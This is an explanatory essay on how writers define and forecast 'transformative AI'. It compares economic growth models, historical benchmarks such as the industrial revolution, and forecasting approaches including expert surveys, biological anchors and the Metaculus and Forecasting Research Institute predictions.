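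These gains are small partly because Jones and Tonetti do not move displaced workers to other tasks. If the workers all move to the remaining tasks, as in the simplified example, output rises by a further factor of 1/*s*, for a total factor of (1/*s*)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>. This equals the example's 1/*s* when σ is zero and 1/*s*<sup>2</sup> when σ is 0.5. In the second case, AI that did 90% of the work could multiply output by 100 instead of 10, and a 30-fold rise would require AI to do about 82% of the work instead of 97%.

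Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates much larger GDP gains than Jones and Tonetti. It uses a language model to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and finds that people could do 34% of them remotely. It then assumes that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced workers move to other tasks. Under these assumptions, US GDP roughly doubles if σ is 0.5, and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. Most of the difference between this doubling and Jones and Tonetti's 50% gain at the same σ comes from the movement of workers.

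The tenfold result depends on a very high σ, which Epoch AI supports partly with evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. US GDP fell by about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had predicted when so many people suddenly began to work from home. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that remote tasks can easily replace tasks done in person. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, most of which lie between 1 and 3.

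Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Office workers who moved home often kept doing the same tasks, so the pandemic may show only that many tasks could already be done remotely. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility, but points out that AI could then take over a larger share of the economy and would still have a large effect. A more serious problem is that a value of σ measured from modest changes may not hold when one kind of work becomes a thousand times more plentiful. A restaurant can replace some waiters with an ordering app, for example, but adding more apps won't replace its cooks.

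*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) do not show who is right. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that published estimates range from below one to above one, and its model uses a chosen value of 0.5.

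### If AI speeds up invention

The calculations so far have treated technology outside the automated tasks as fixed. If AI also speeds up research, new ideas could improve the machines that do the automated tasks and let machines take over other tasks. A richer economy could then pay for more research, which would lead to further automation.

Jones and Tonetti modeled this cycle using US data since 1950. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after that year, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, the gain came mostly from using machines for more tasks, rather than from improving the machines on tasks they already did. Their measure of past automation is uncertain because it comes from queries to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and the estimate falls to 57% if tasks are harder to substitute than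 they assume.

They then project the model forward in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this result is better read as a sign of extreme acceleration than as a forecast.

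If people must always do some essential tasks, economic growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. AI that could do 95% of all tasks might therefore make society much richer, but growth might then fall below today's rate.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, disputes Jones and Tonetti's timing. It predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than they allow. Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly. According to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

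Korinek, Jones and colleagues show that economic growth can be fast for a while even if AI is far from doing everything. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is growing by 15% a year. Yet GDP in 2030 is only 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Growth is so high because most of the gain arrives after 2027, and that rate could not last for decades unless AI took over much more of the work.

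Faster invention contributes little to that result, raising labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues think this is likely a lower bound, since their model stops at 2030 and leaves out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other. Over a longer period, Restrepo expects AGI to automate all the essential work in science, after which technology would advance as fast as computing power grew. He finds that this could sustain exponential growth even with a shrinking population, but would not make growth explode.

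Faster invention offers narrow AI a way past the 1/*s* limit. If a system that was good only at engineering designed machines to do the remaining physical work, *s* would shrink without the system becoming more general. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas can also make people more productive at the tasks they keep. How much this helps depends on whether the inventions apply to the tasks that hold everything else back. A much better battery, for example, would be of little use to someone sitting up with a confused patient.

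## How large must the change be, and must it already have happened?

Karnofsky sets a high bar for transformative AI by comparing its effects to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Other writers use the term for AI that causes a change about as large as the spread of electricity, and some use a rate of economic growth instead of a historical comparison. Some definitions require that society has already changed, while others require only that the AI could change society if people used it.

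### Three sizes of change

Writers have compared AI with past developments that differ greatly in importance. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, the political scientist Michael Horowitz likened it to electricity and the combustion engine. A year later, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed American attitudes to AI, used "transformative AI" for advanced systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". As Muehlhauser's charts showed, the industrial revolution was a much larger change than electricity or the combustion engine.

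Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to sort out these uses in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, an early draft of their paper on AI's transformative potential. They concluded that the core of the idea is practically irreversible change. Such changes differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for the time they take). Electricity changed almost everything people do, so its effects were broader than those of nuclear weapons, which mostly changed war and diplomacy. But electricity did not change long-run measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did.

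The later version of the paper turns this into three levels. AI is narrowly transformative if it could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. It is transformative if the change could reach most important aspects of life, and one sign would be a rise in productivity across the economy. It is radically transformative if the effects could also be extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress or reverse trends that had seemed irreversible.

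| Historical comparison | 2019 draft | Later version | Karnofsky's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in war | Transformative | Narrowly transformative | Below the bar |
| Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Transformative | Transformative | Below the bar |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Radically transformative | Radically transformative | Transformative |

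The 2019 draft had only two levels, and the lower one grouped nuclear power with electricity. Neither version uses "transformative AI" as Karnofsky did. His term now names the middle level, a much smaller change than he had in mind, and what he meant is now called "radically transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to draw attention to changes on the scale of electricity, which they thought AI policy researchers neglected. They also noted that many people considered the highest level centuries away or impossible, and might be more willing to discuss a lower one. Their choice left the term with two standard meanings.

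Some writers use both meanings at once. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, presents AI as a general purpose technology under the heading of the Industrial Revolution, and predicts that it will automate tasks rather than entire jobs. A general purpose technology belongs to the middle level and the Industrial Revolution to the highest, so a reader cannot tell how large a change to expect.

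Irreversibility alone is a poor guide to importance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and now almost impossible to replace, although many people think its layout inefficient. They exclude such cases by requiring that the change affect an important domain. Whether a change is irreversible also depends on the tools available. They suggest that radically transformative AI might easily reverse inequalities left by colonialism, which had seemed permanent.

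The levels also form a single scale, even though breadth and extremity can vary separately. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge this and say they chose examples in which the two rise together. A change that was extreme but mostly confined to politics, such as surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent, has no obvious place on it. The 2019 draft had a third dimension, fundamentality, which is how far a change affects the basic ways people live, work and organise. Dropping it matters most for the agricultural revolution. The draft calls the resulting rise of civilisation perhaps the most fundamental change in history, but nobody has good measurements of how extreme it was.

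Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether radically transformative AI would follow a period of smaller changes or arrive without that warning, because past technologies don't follow a single pattern. Steam power came before most of the industrial revolution, and people domesticated plants before they built large settled societies. In those cases a single important technology gave some early sign of what was coming. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, led to no broader transformation, at least not directly.

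### Numerical thresholds

In a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. She took the factor of ten from the industrial revolution. By her rough figures, gross world product grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. If the world economy now grows by 3% a year, a tenfold increase would bring growth to 30% a year.

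*The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists annual growth of at least 30% as one of several possible markers of transformative AI. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the same economists' *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) instead defines the term as AI that increases the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) by at least 3 to 5 times its historical averages.

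The two thresholds are far apart. The table uses assumed historical growth rates of 1% a year for TFP and 3% for world output. The last column shows how long each would take to grow 30-fold, roughly the increase in world GDP per person that followed the industrial revolution.

| What grows | Annual rate | Increase after 20 years | Time to rise 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, historical rate | 1% | 1.2 times | About 340 years |
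| TFP, three times as fast | 3% | 1.8 times | About 115 years |
| TFP, five times as fast | 5% | 2.7 times | About 70 years |
| World output, recent rate | 3% | 1.8 times | About 115 years |
| World output, ten times as fast | 30% | 190 times | About 13 years |

The 190 and the 2.7 measure different things. Output also grows when people use more labour and capital, but TFP excludes that growth. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) contrasts TFP with the more common measure, labour productivity, which is GDP per hour of work. If a factory gives each worker a second machine, output per hour may rise even though the machines are no better. Economists call this capital deepening, and the research organisation RAND notes that it does not always lead to lasting gains in efficiency.

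Faster TFP growth usually raises output by more than the table suggests, because a richer economy also invests in more capital. In the standard textbook model, if capital earns a third of income, TFP growth of 3% to 5% a year eventually raises output per worker by 4.5% to 7.5% a year. Over 20 years, those rates multiply output per worker by 2.4 to 4.2, which is a large increase but far less than 190.

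AI could also do the reverse, producing rapid growth in output but little in TFP. If machines could do all work, including building more machines, output could double every time the stock of machines doubled, even if each machine were no more productive than before. Such an economy might meet Cotra's threshold but not the one based on TFP. The choice of measure can therefore affect which kinds of AI count as transformative, as well as how large the change must be.

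The TFP definition's "at least 3 to 5 times" could mean that three is enough or that the right minimum lies somewhere in that range. As Wladawsky-Berger reports it, the definition also sets no minimum period. If TFP grew by 5% a year for three years and then went back to 1%, it would end up only about 12% higher than if growth had stayed at 1%. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, explain that such a burst is possible because some innovations speed up productivity growth while firms adopt them, and the effect fades when the market is saturated. General purpose technologies and new methods of invention raise growth for much longer. A threshold for transformative AI would need to distinguish a temporary burst from this longer-lasting growth.

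Outside this literature, "transformative" growth can mean much less. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite a 2016 report from the consulting firm Accenture that promised "a transformative effect on growth", by which it meant that growth rates in developed countries would double by 2035. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses "transformative" in its title for a modest alternative to the tenfold kind of growth that Cotra had in mind.

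Even a doubling of the growth rate would be large by the standards of ordinary economic debate. Syverson (2026), discussing a recent acceleration in productivity and AI's possible part in it, considers a sustained rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. After 20 years, this would make productivity about 15% higher than it would have been at the old rate. Even the most extreme scenario that Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled, in which GDP grows by 15% a year in 2030, reaches only half of the 30% mark.

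### What "comparable to the industrial revolution" compares

None of these thresholds resembles Britain's growth during the industrial revolution. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output per person grew by about half a percent a year or less between 1760 and 1830. Even at half a percent every year, output per person would have risen by only about 40% over the whole period. Total output grew faster because the population was rising, but still by less than 2% a year.

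AI that only matched those growth rates would change nothing, so "comparable" must refer to something else. Cotra compares proportional accelerations. Growth rose tenfold then, from 0.1% to 1%, so the equivalent now would be a rise from 3% to 30%. But the historical increase was also a gain of 0.9 percentage points, and adding that to 3% gives a threshold of 3.9% instead. After 20 years of growth at that rate, the world economy would be about 19% larger than it would otherwise have been.

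One reason to compare growth rates by ratio rather than by difference is that a given number of percentage points matters much more to an economy that hardly grows than to one that already doubles every 23 years. The world economy's doubling time fell from about 700 years to about 70, and a fall from 23 years to under three would be roughly similar in proportion. A tenfold acceleration is therefore a reasonable reading of Karnofsky's comparison, though the history is also consistent with other readings.

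A second reading is based on total gains instead of growth rates. AI might be transformative if it eventually brought about another 30-fold rise in GDP per person, even if that took 200 years and many people would notice nothing unusual in a given decade. A third reading is based on daily life. Farming and industry changed where most people lived and what they did all day, and AI might do the same without producing any particular growth rate.

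Recent writing on the economics of AI often adds speed to the comparison. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit Karnofsky with a definition in which the transition happens much faster than the earlier revolutions, but his 2016 wording has no such condition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) refers to change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". In Forbes, McKendrick (2026) reports on a statement by economists warning that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a vastly shorter time.

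Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal helped organise that statement, but it describes a larger change than their own definition requires. If TFP grew at five times its historical rate, productivity would take about 70 years to rise 30-fold. That is faster than the industrial revolution, which took around two centuries, but AI could meet their definition long before its effects matched or exceeded those of the industrial revolution.

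### Realised, assured and potential effect

Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that could speed up world growth tenfold. By 2035, so many firms and governments depend on it that nobody could realistically stop the transition. By 2045, the change is plain in wages, output and the way people live. Transformative AI arrived in 2030 if the system only needs the potential to cause the change, in 2035 if the change must be assured, and in 2045 if it must have happened. If a government had locked the system away in 2031 and nobody had built another, transformative AI would have arrived only under the first test.

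Karnofsky's definition comes closest to requiring that the change has already happened. He wrote of "potential future AI that precipitates a transition". Here "potential" means that the AI does not exist yet, but it must still bring about the transition to qualify. This protects the term from inflated claims, since a company cannot make its product transformative by announcing what it might do. The drawback is that confirmation comes late, perhaps decades after the decisions that mattered.

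Official statistics could further delay recognition of a transformation. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, warn that its early stages would be hard to see in current figures. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise two of the reasons: GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If a free AI tutor replaced a paid tutor, a family could be better off while measured output fell.

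Measured growth could even stay low after machines had taken over all work. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives an example in which automation is complete, a new good appears, and GDP then grows by only 1.5% a year. Growth figures can stay low because they weight each good by how much people spend on it. If the output of one good doubled every year but the good accounted for only one sixty-seventh of spending, it would add about 1.5 percentage points to growth. Economists usually raise a different problem with new goods, which is that GDP ignores the benefit to buyers who would have paid more than the initial price.

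GDP alone therefore can't show how large an effect AI has already had. Low growth would be good evidence against Cotra's tenfold acceleration, because that is a claim about growth, but weaker evidence against Karnofsky's original comparison, which also covers changes in how people live and who holds power.

The idea of assured effect comes from Muehlhauser's footnote about 1810, by which time events may already have "locked in" the industrial revolution's eventual impact. An assured change is one that nobody can prevent even though it hasn't happened yet, unlike Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "irreversible change", which has already happened and can't be undone. For anyone trying to influence the outcome, the date when the effect becomes assured may be the most important of the three, because some options are no longer available after it.

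It is also the hardest to observe. In 1810 world GDP per person was still close to the range in which it had moved for millennia, so Muehlhauser's charts up to that year would have shown almost no sign of the change. Anyone who called the effect assured then would have had to predict that no war, shortage or change of policy would stop industry from spreading. Even historians, who know what followed, still argue about when the outcome stopped being in doubt.

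Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid the difficulty by defining all three levels in the later version as AI "with the potential" to lead to a given change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of system will do to society. Cotra makes potential more exact by specifying that people use the software wherever it is profitable. Epoch AI applies a similar condition in *Explosive Growth from AI*, asking whether growth might rise tenfold "once advanced AI systems are widely deployed".

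Cotra's condition sets aside some obstacles to transformation but not others. A powerful system can pass her test even if its developer keeps it private or hospitals are slow to adopt it, because the test assumes that it is used wherever that would be profitable. A general system fails if running it costs more than employing the people it would replace, because using it would not be profitable. It is less clear how the test treats legal limits. If a law bans AI from signing prescriptions, one could set the law aside as a barrier to adoption, or count the fines as a cost that makes the use unprofitable.

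### When potential turns into capability

If a definition of transformative AI assumes widespread use, whether a system qualifies depends largely on what it can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) is an extreme example. It defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people and thereby, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. Only the last part, the automation of labour, describes an effect on society. The rest is close to the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that AI Impacts used in its surveys, except that HLMI must also be cheaper than human workers.

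Economists often describe transformative AI by its abilities, even when they also define it by its effects. For a conference in September 2025, Agrawal and colleagues asked contributors to assume that a technology like a "country of geniuses in a data center" existed and to work out what would follow. Dario Amodei's phrase refers to millions of systems that equal or surpass the world's brightest minds in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Most definitions of AGI require much less. One of the conference papers, *Transformative AI and Firms*, also sets aside the exact definition of AGI and treats transformative AI as a set of assumed capabilities.

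If transformative AI means AI that multiplies TFP growth by three to five, then it speeds up growth by definition. An economist who wants to investigate its effect on growth has to define it some other way, and capability is the obvious choice. In the same volume, the economist Ben Jones assumes unlimited machine intelligence and finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would still limit the speed of innovation. If the term were defined by realised effect, his result could only mean that the AI was not transformative.

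A system's potential effect depends on the economy around it as well as on its capability. In Jones and Tonetti's calculations, the same AI raised GDP modestly or more than tripled it, depending on the elasticity of substitution. Two economists could therefore agree on everything a system can do but disagree about whether it has the potential to transform society. Testing the system would not settle the disagreement, because it is about how easily cheap cognitive work can replace everything else.

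### Is the term too vague to use?

Writers on AI disagree about whether the term is clear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call it "poorly defined and often used ambiguously". *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, a post from Convergence Analysis, calls it "well-defined within the existing AI literature". They disagree partly because writers on AI risk mostly use the industrial-revolution meaning, while consultants and economists use several others.

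The objection that the term is too vague combines two complaints, that it is vague and that it is ambiguous. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does, and ambiguous if it has separate meanings, as "bank" does. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" is vague, but historians use "industrial revolution" productively even though it is also vague and they don't agree on the year it began. Some cases are still clear. AI that saved office workers an hour a week would not qualify as transformative, and AI that made the world economy double every three years would.

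This vagueness may also be hard to remove. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that a threshold on any single indicator would mark a sharp boundary. They propose watching many indicators together, including productivity, wages, interest rates, the rise of new industries and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. They also show that an exact threshold, such as AI being able to do 80% of human tasks, can fail because the set of tasks people do keeps changing. Machines have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. Karnofsky's choice of 2016 as a fixed baseline avoids that problem, but it measures AI against an economy that grows more out of date each year.

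Ambiguity is the more serious complaint, because the meanings differ so much. Someone who expects "transformative AI" within ten years may mean AI with an impact like that of electricity or like that of the invention of farming, and may mean that it will exist by then or that it will already have changed the world. Writers can easily fix this by stating how large the change is and whether it must already have happened, but few do. How much more precision is useful depends on the purpose. A government deciding whether to prepare at all doesn't need to choose between growth of 10% and 30%, since either would overwhelm its current plans, but people betting on the outcome have to agree on the number, the measure and the date.

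## How do forecasters use the term, and how does the choice of target change a forecast?

A forecaster has to decide what would count as the event before estimating its date. One reason to choose transformative AI (TAI) is that, as Karnofsky noted, it covers every path to a transformative effect, whether through narrow or general AI. Another is that the forecaster doesn't have to judge how closely a machine's mind resembles a person's.

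Nobody has a method for predicting an industrial revolution directly, so forecasters must translate it into something that experts can estimate or a model can calculate, such as a share of tasks, an amount of computing power or an interest rate. The forecast date depends partly on how they translate it.

### Asking experts about a share of work

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines TAI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least 50% of economically useful work. The researchers surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. ICML and IJCAI were general research conferences, while HLAI was about human-level AI and included the annual AGI conference. The researchers collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, including 45 from HLAI.

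Respondents answered questions about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. They never saw the term "transformative AI" or any term for AGI. They estimated when AI could feasibly do a given percentage of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. In some questions, many narrow systems could cover the tasks between them, and in others a single broadly capable system had to do them all. The table shows the median number of years respondents gave for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of each outcome.

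| Share of tasks | Kind of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many narrow systems | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| 90% | Many narrow systems | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 90% | One broad system | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| 99% | Many narrow systems | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| 99% | One broad system | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

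The share of tasks affected the forecasts much more than generality did. Requiring a single system added 7.5 years to the median year for a 50% chance when the target was 90% of tasks, and nothing when it was 99%. Raising the share from 50% to 99% added 40 years, so the same respondents expected "transformative AI" in about 2028 if the term meant half of all tasks and in about 2068 if it meant nearly all.

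Individual answers varied widely. The median estimate of the share of tasks that AI could already do was 21.5%, but estimates covered the whole possible range. Fifteen respondents gave at least one date so distant that Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted it as "never".

The translation also lost part of the definition, which requires AI to have replaced people and changed society, because the questions were only about what would be feasible. The questions also counted distinct tasks, so a rare task had the same weight as one that employs millions, and half of all tasks could be much less than half of all work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still concluded that people should expect further progress in AI to transform society before the decade was over, although their respondents had not answered any question about society.

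### From computing power to a date

Cotra's 2020 report defined TAI by a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, but growth plays no part in the calculation that produced her dates. That calculation, known as the biological-anchors model, starts from the human brain:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, and assume that software running at a comparable rate could have comparable abilities.
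2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such software. Cotra used several biological reference points, or anchors, ranging from the computation one brain performs on the way to adulthood to the far larger amount that evolution required.
3. Forecast the largest training run that a developer could afford each year, using trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms.
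4. Compare the two amounts year by year. Because both are uncertain, the result is a probability for each year, not a single date.

Some invented figures show how the date depends on the inputs. Suppose that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that the largest affordable run today is 10<sup>24</sup>. If the affordable amount doubles every year, training becomes affordable in about 20 years. If training takes 1,000 times as many operations, it becomes affordable in about 30. RAND's 2026 review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warns that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the date by decades. It adds that the model assumes a link between brain-sized computing power and AGI without demonstrating one.

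Cotra's model begins by replacing the impact target with a capability target. It predicts when somebody could afford to train software that matches a skilled person. Cotra's main example was a system that could do whatever an educated professional can do remotely from a computer, at no greater cost. The claim that such software would make the economy grow ten times as fast is a separate assumption, and Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links gives a reason to doubt it. The model also mostly leaves out narrow systems that might transform society without matching a person, so it loses some of the breadth that made the impact target attractive.

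Cotra's median date for TAI was 2050, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). She gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2030 and a 20% chance that it would not arrive until after 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. RAND's review attributes the shift to faster progress in algorithms and computing than she had originally assumed. Cotra was also using a somewhat less demanding target, AI that could take over much of AI research, so her two medians are not for exactly the same event.

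Other forecasters have made similar substitutions. Tom Davidson's 2023 model forecasts when AI will be able to do all the cognitive tasks people do, with a median of 2043. Chow and colleagues define TAI by economic growth of more than 30% a year, but they say the difference in definitions doesn't matter for their purposes because Davidson's kind of AI would plausibly speed up growth very quickly.

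### A chain of ten conditions

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that included a question about the probability of AGI by 2043. Open Philanthropy defined AGI as something like AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) called this "transformative AGI", combining the two terms. They interpreted the definition as requiring such systems to be in large-scale use by 2043.

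They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held. In each row, the last column of the table shows the product of the probabilities from the top row through that row.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability if the conditions above hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
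| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
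| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The choice of target can change a forecast greatly even when the forecasters and their evidence stay the same. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it more likely than not that people would invent the algorithms by 2043. They gave a 24% chance of also having AGI that learns faster than people, and 0.4% once they also required low costs, robots, mass production and no major disruptions. Karnofsky's definition of TAI doesn't require all of this, since an expensive system without a robot body might still transform society through scientific research.

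The cost condition lowers the total more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100 times within 15 years, so AGI could meet the condition only if it needed about a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. On a bell curve with that spread, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is about 17%, close to the 16% they gave for the cost condition.

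Restrepo cites a much lower range for the brain. Using the middle of that range, 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, raises the probability of meeting the cost condition to about 55%. The probability of meeting all ten conditions is still only about 1.4%, so the low forecast does not depend on this one estimate.

A more general objection is that the conditions are correlated. If AGI could learn faster than people and work for less than $25 an hour, companies would have a vast supply of cheap engineering labor to design robots and chip factories. Someone who estimated the probabilities of the later conditions while picturing today's world would set them too low, and multiplying the estimates would compound the error.

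Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and replied that their figures are conditional and assume far faster construction of chip factories and power plants than today's. They also argued that some of the correlations reduce the total, since progress towards AGI would alarm governments and make regulation and war more likely.

The reply is mathematically correct, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however strongly the events are correlated, but it does not show that the individual figures are right. If all ten probabilities were 80%, the product would be 11%, more than 25 times their result. Few people can estimate the chance of cheap robots, given affordable AGI, accurately enough to rule out errors of that size.

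### Forecasts in 2026

These forecasts are three to eight years old, and AI has advanced quickly since. The most prominent newer forecasts mostly predict capabilities rather than effects on society.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports results for AGI defined as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two AGI questions with less demanding criteria. The dates below come from its July 2026 list of AGI questions.

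| Forecasters | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, as defined by the institute | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as defined by the institute | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

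The institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, which makes them look earlier than they should beside the others. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Half of that probability falls by 2050, which implies very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then.

Metaculus needs criteria that a moderator can check. RAND's review points out that such criteria are narrower than most ideas of AGI, and therefore easier to meet. This probably makes the site's forecast dates for AGI earlier. The site's forecasts have been accurate on short-term questions, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

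The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. This is a much narrower target than AGI, because an automated coder would not have to practise law or run a hospital. Forecasters care about it because it might speed up AI development, which could bring AGI or a transformation of society sooner.

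Forecasters can also measure progress in coding. METR estimates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. RAND's review reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, would take around 23 months at the older rate and 14 at the newer one. METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so forecasters cannot easily check which rate still holds. An AI that could finish month-long tasks half the time would also not necessarily be able to replace every programmer.

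### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differences in what forecasters are predicting. It distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. A similar delay after Metaculus's forecast date of 2032 would put the effects of AGI between 2052 and 2072, although software can spread much faster than electric motors.

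The current forecasts partly support this explanation. Metaculus's forecasts for its two questions differ by four years, even though the same website hosts both. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters predicted the same event, and their medians are only three years apart. In the panel's first published results, from 2025, the median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". This prediction about impact suggests that many experts expect very large effects a decade before the median date for AGI. But a technology of the century could be much less important than the industrial revolution, so this is not a forecast of TAI in Karnofsky's sense.

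Forecasters still disagree widely even when the target is the same. The judges of Open Philanthropy's contest put the probability of its version of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the definition more strictly, requiring large-scale deployment, which may explain part of the gap, but the judges also differed widely among themselves. Chow and colleagues describe a survey by Korinek and others in which AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence was before 2050, while economists' was after 2070. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, people at the HLAI conference gave earlier dates in every scenario than people at the other two conferences.

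Forecasters also disagree on questions that leave hardly any room for interpretation. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. According to RAND's review, definitions explain only part of the disagreement, and people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

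Some differences between forecasts may come from how the questions are worded rather than from definitions. The AI Impacts surveys have shown a puzzling gap between tasks and occupations since 2016, when researchers' median forecast was 45 years for automating every task and 120 years for every job. RAND's review attributes the 2023 gap to the later date, for "full automation of labour", requiring deployment as well as capability. But the 2023 questionnaire asked about feasibility, not adoption.

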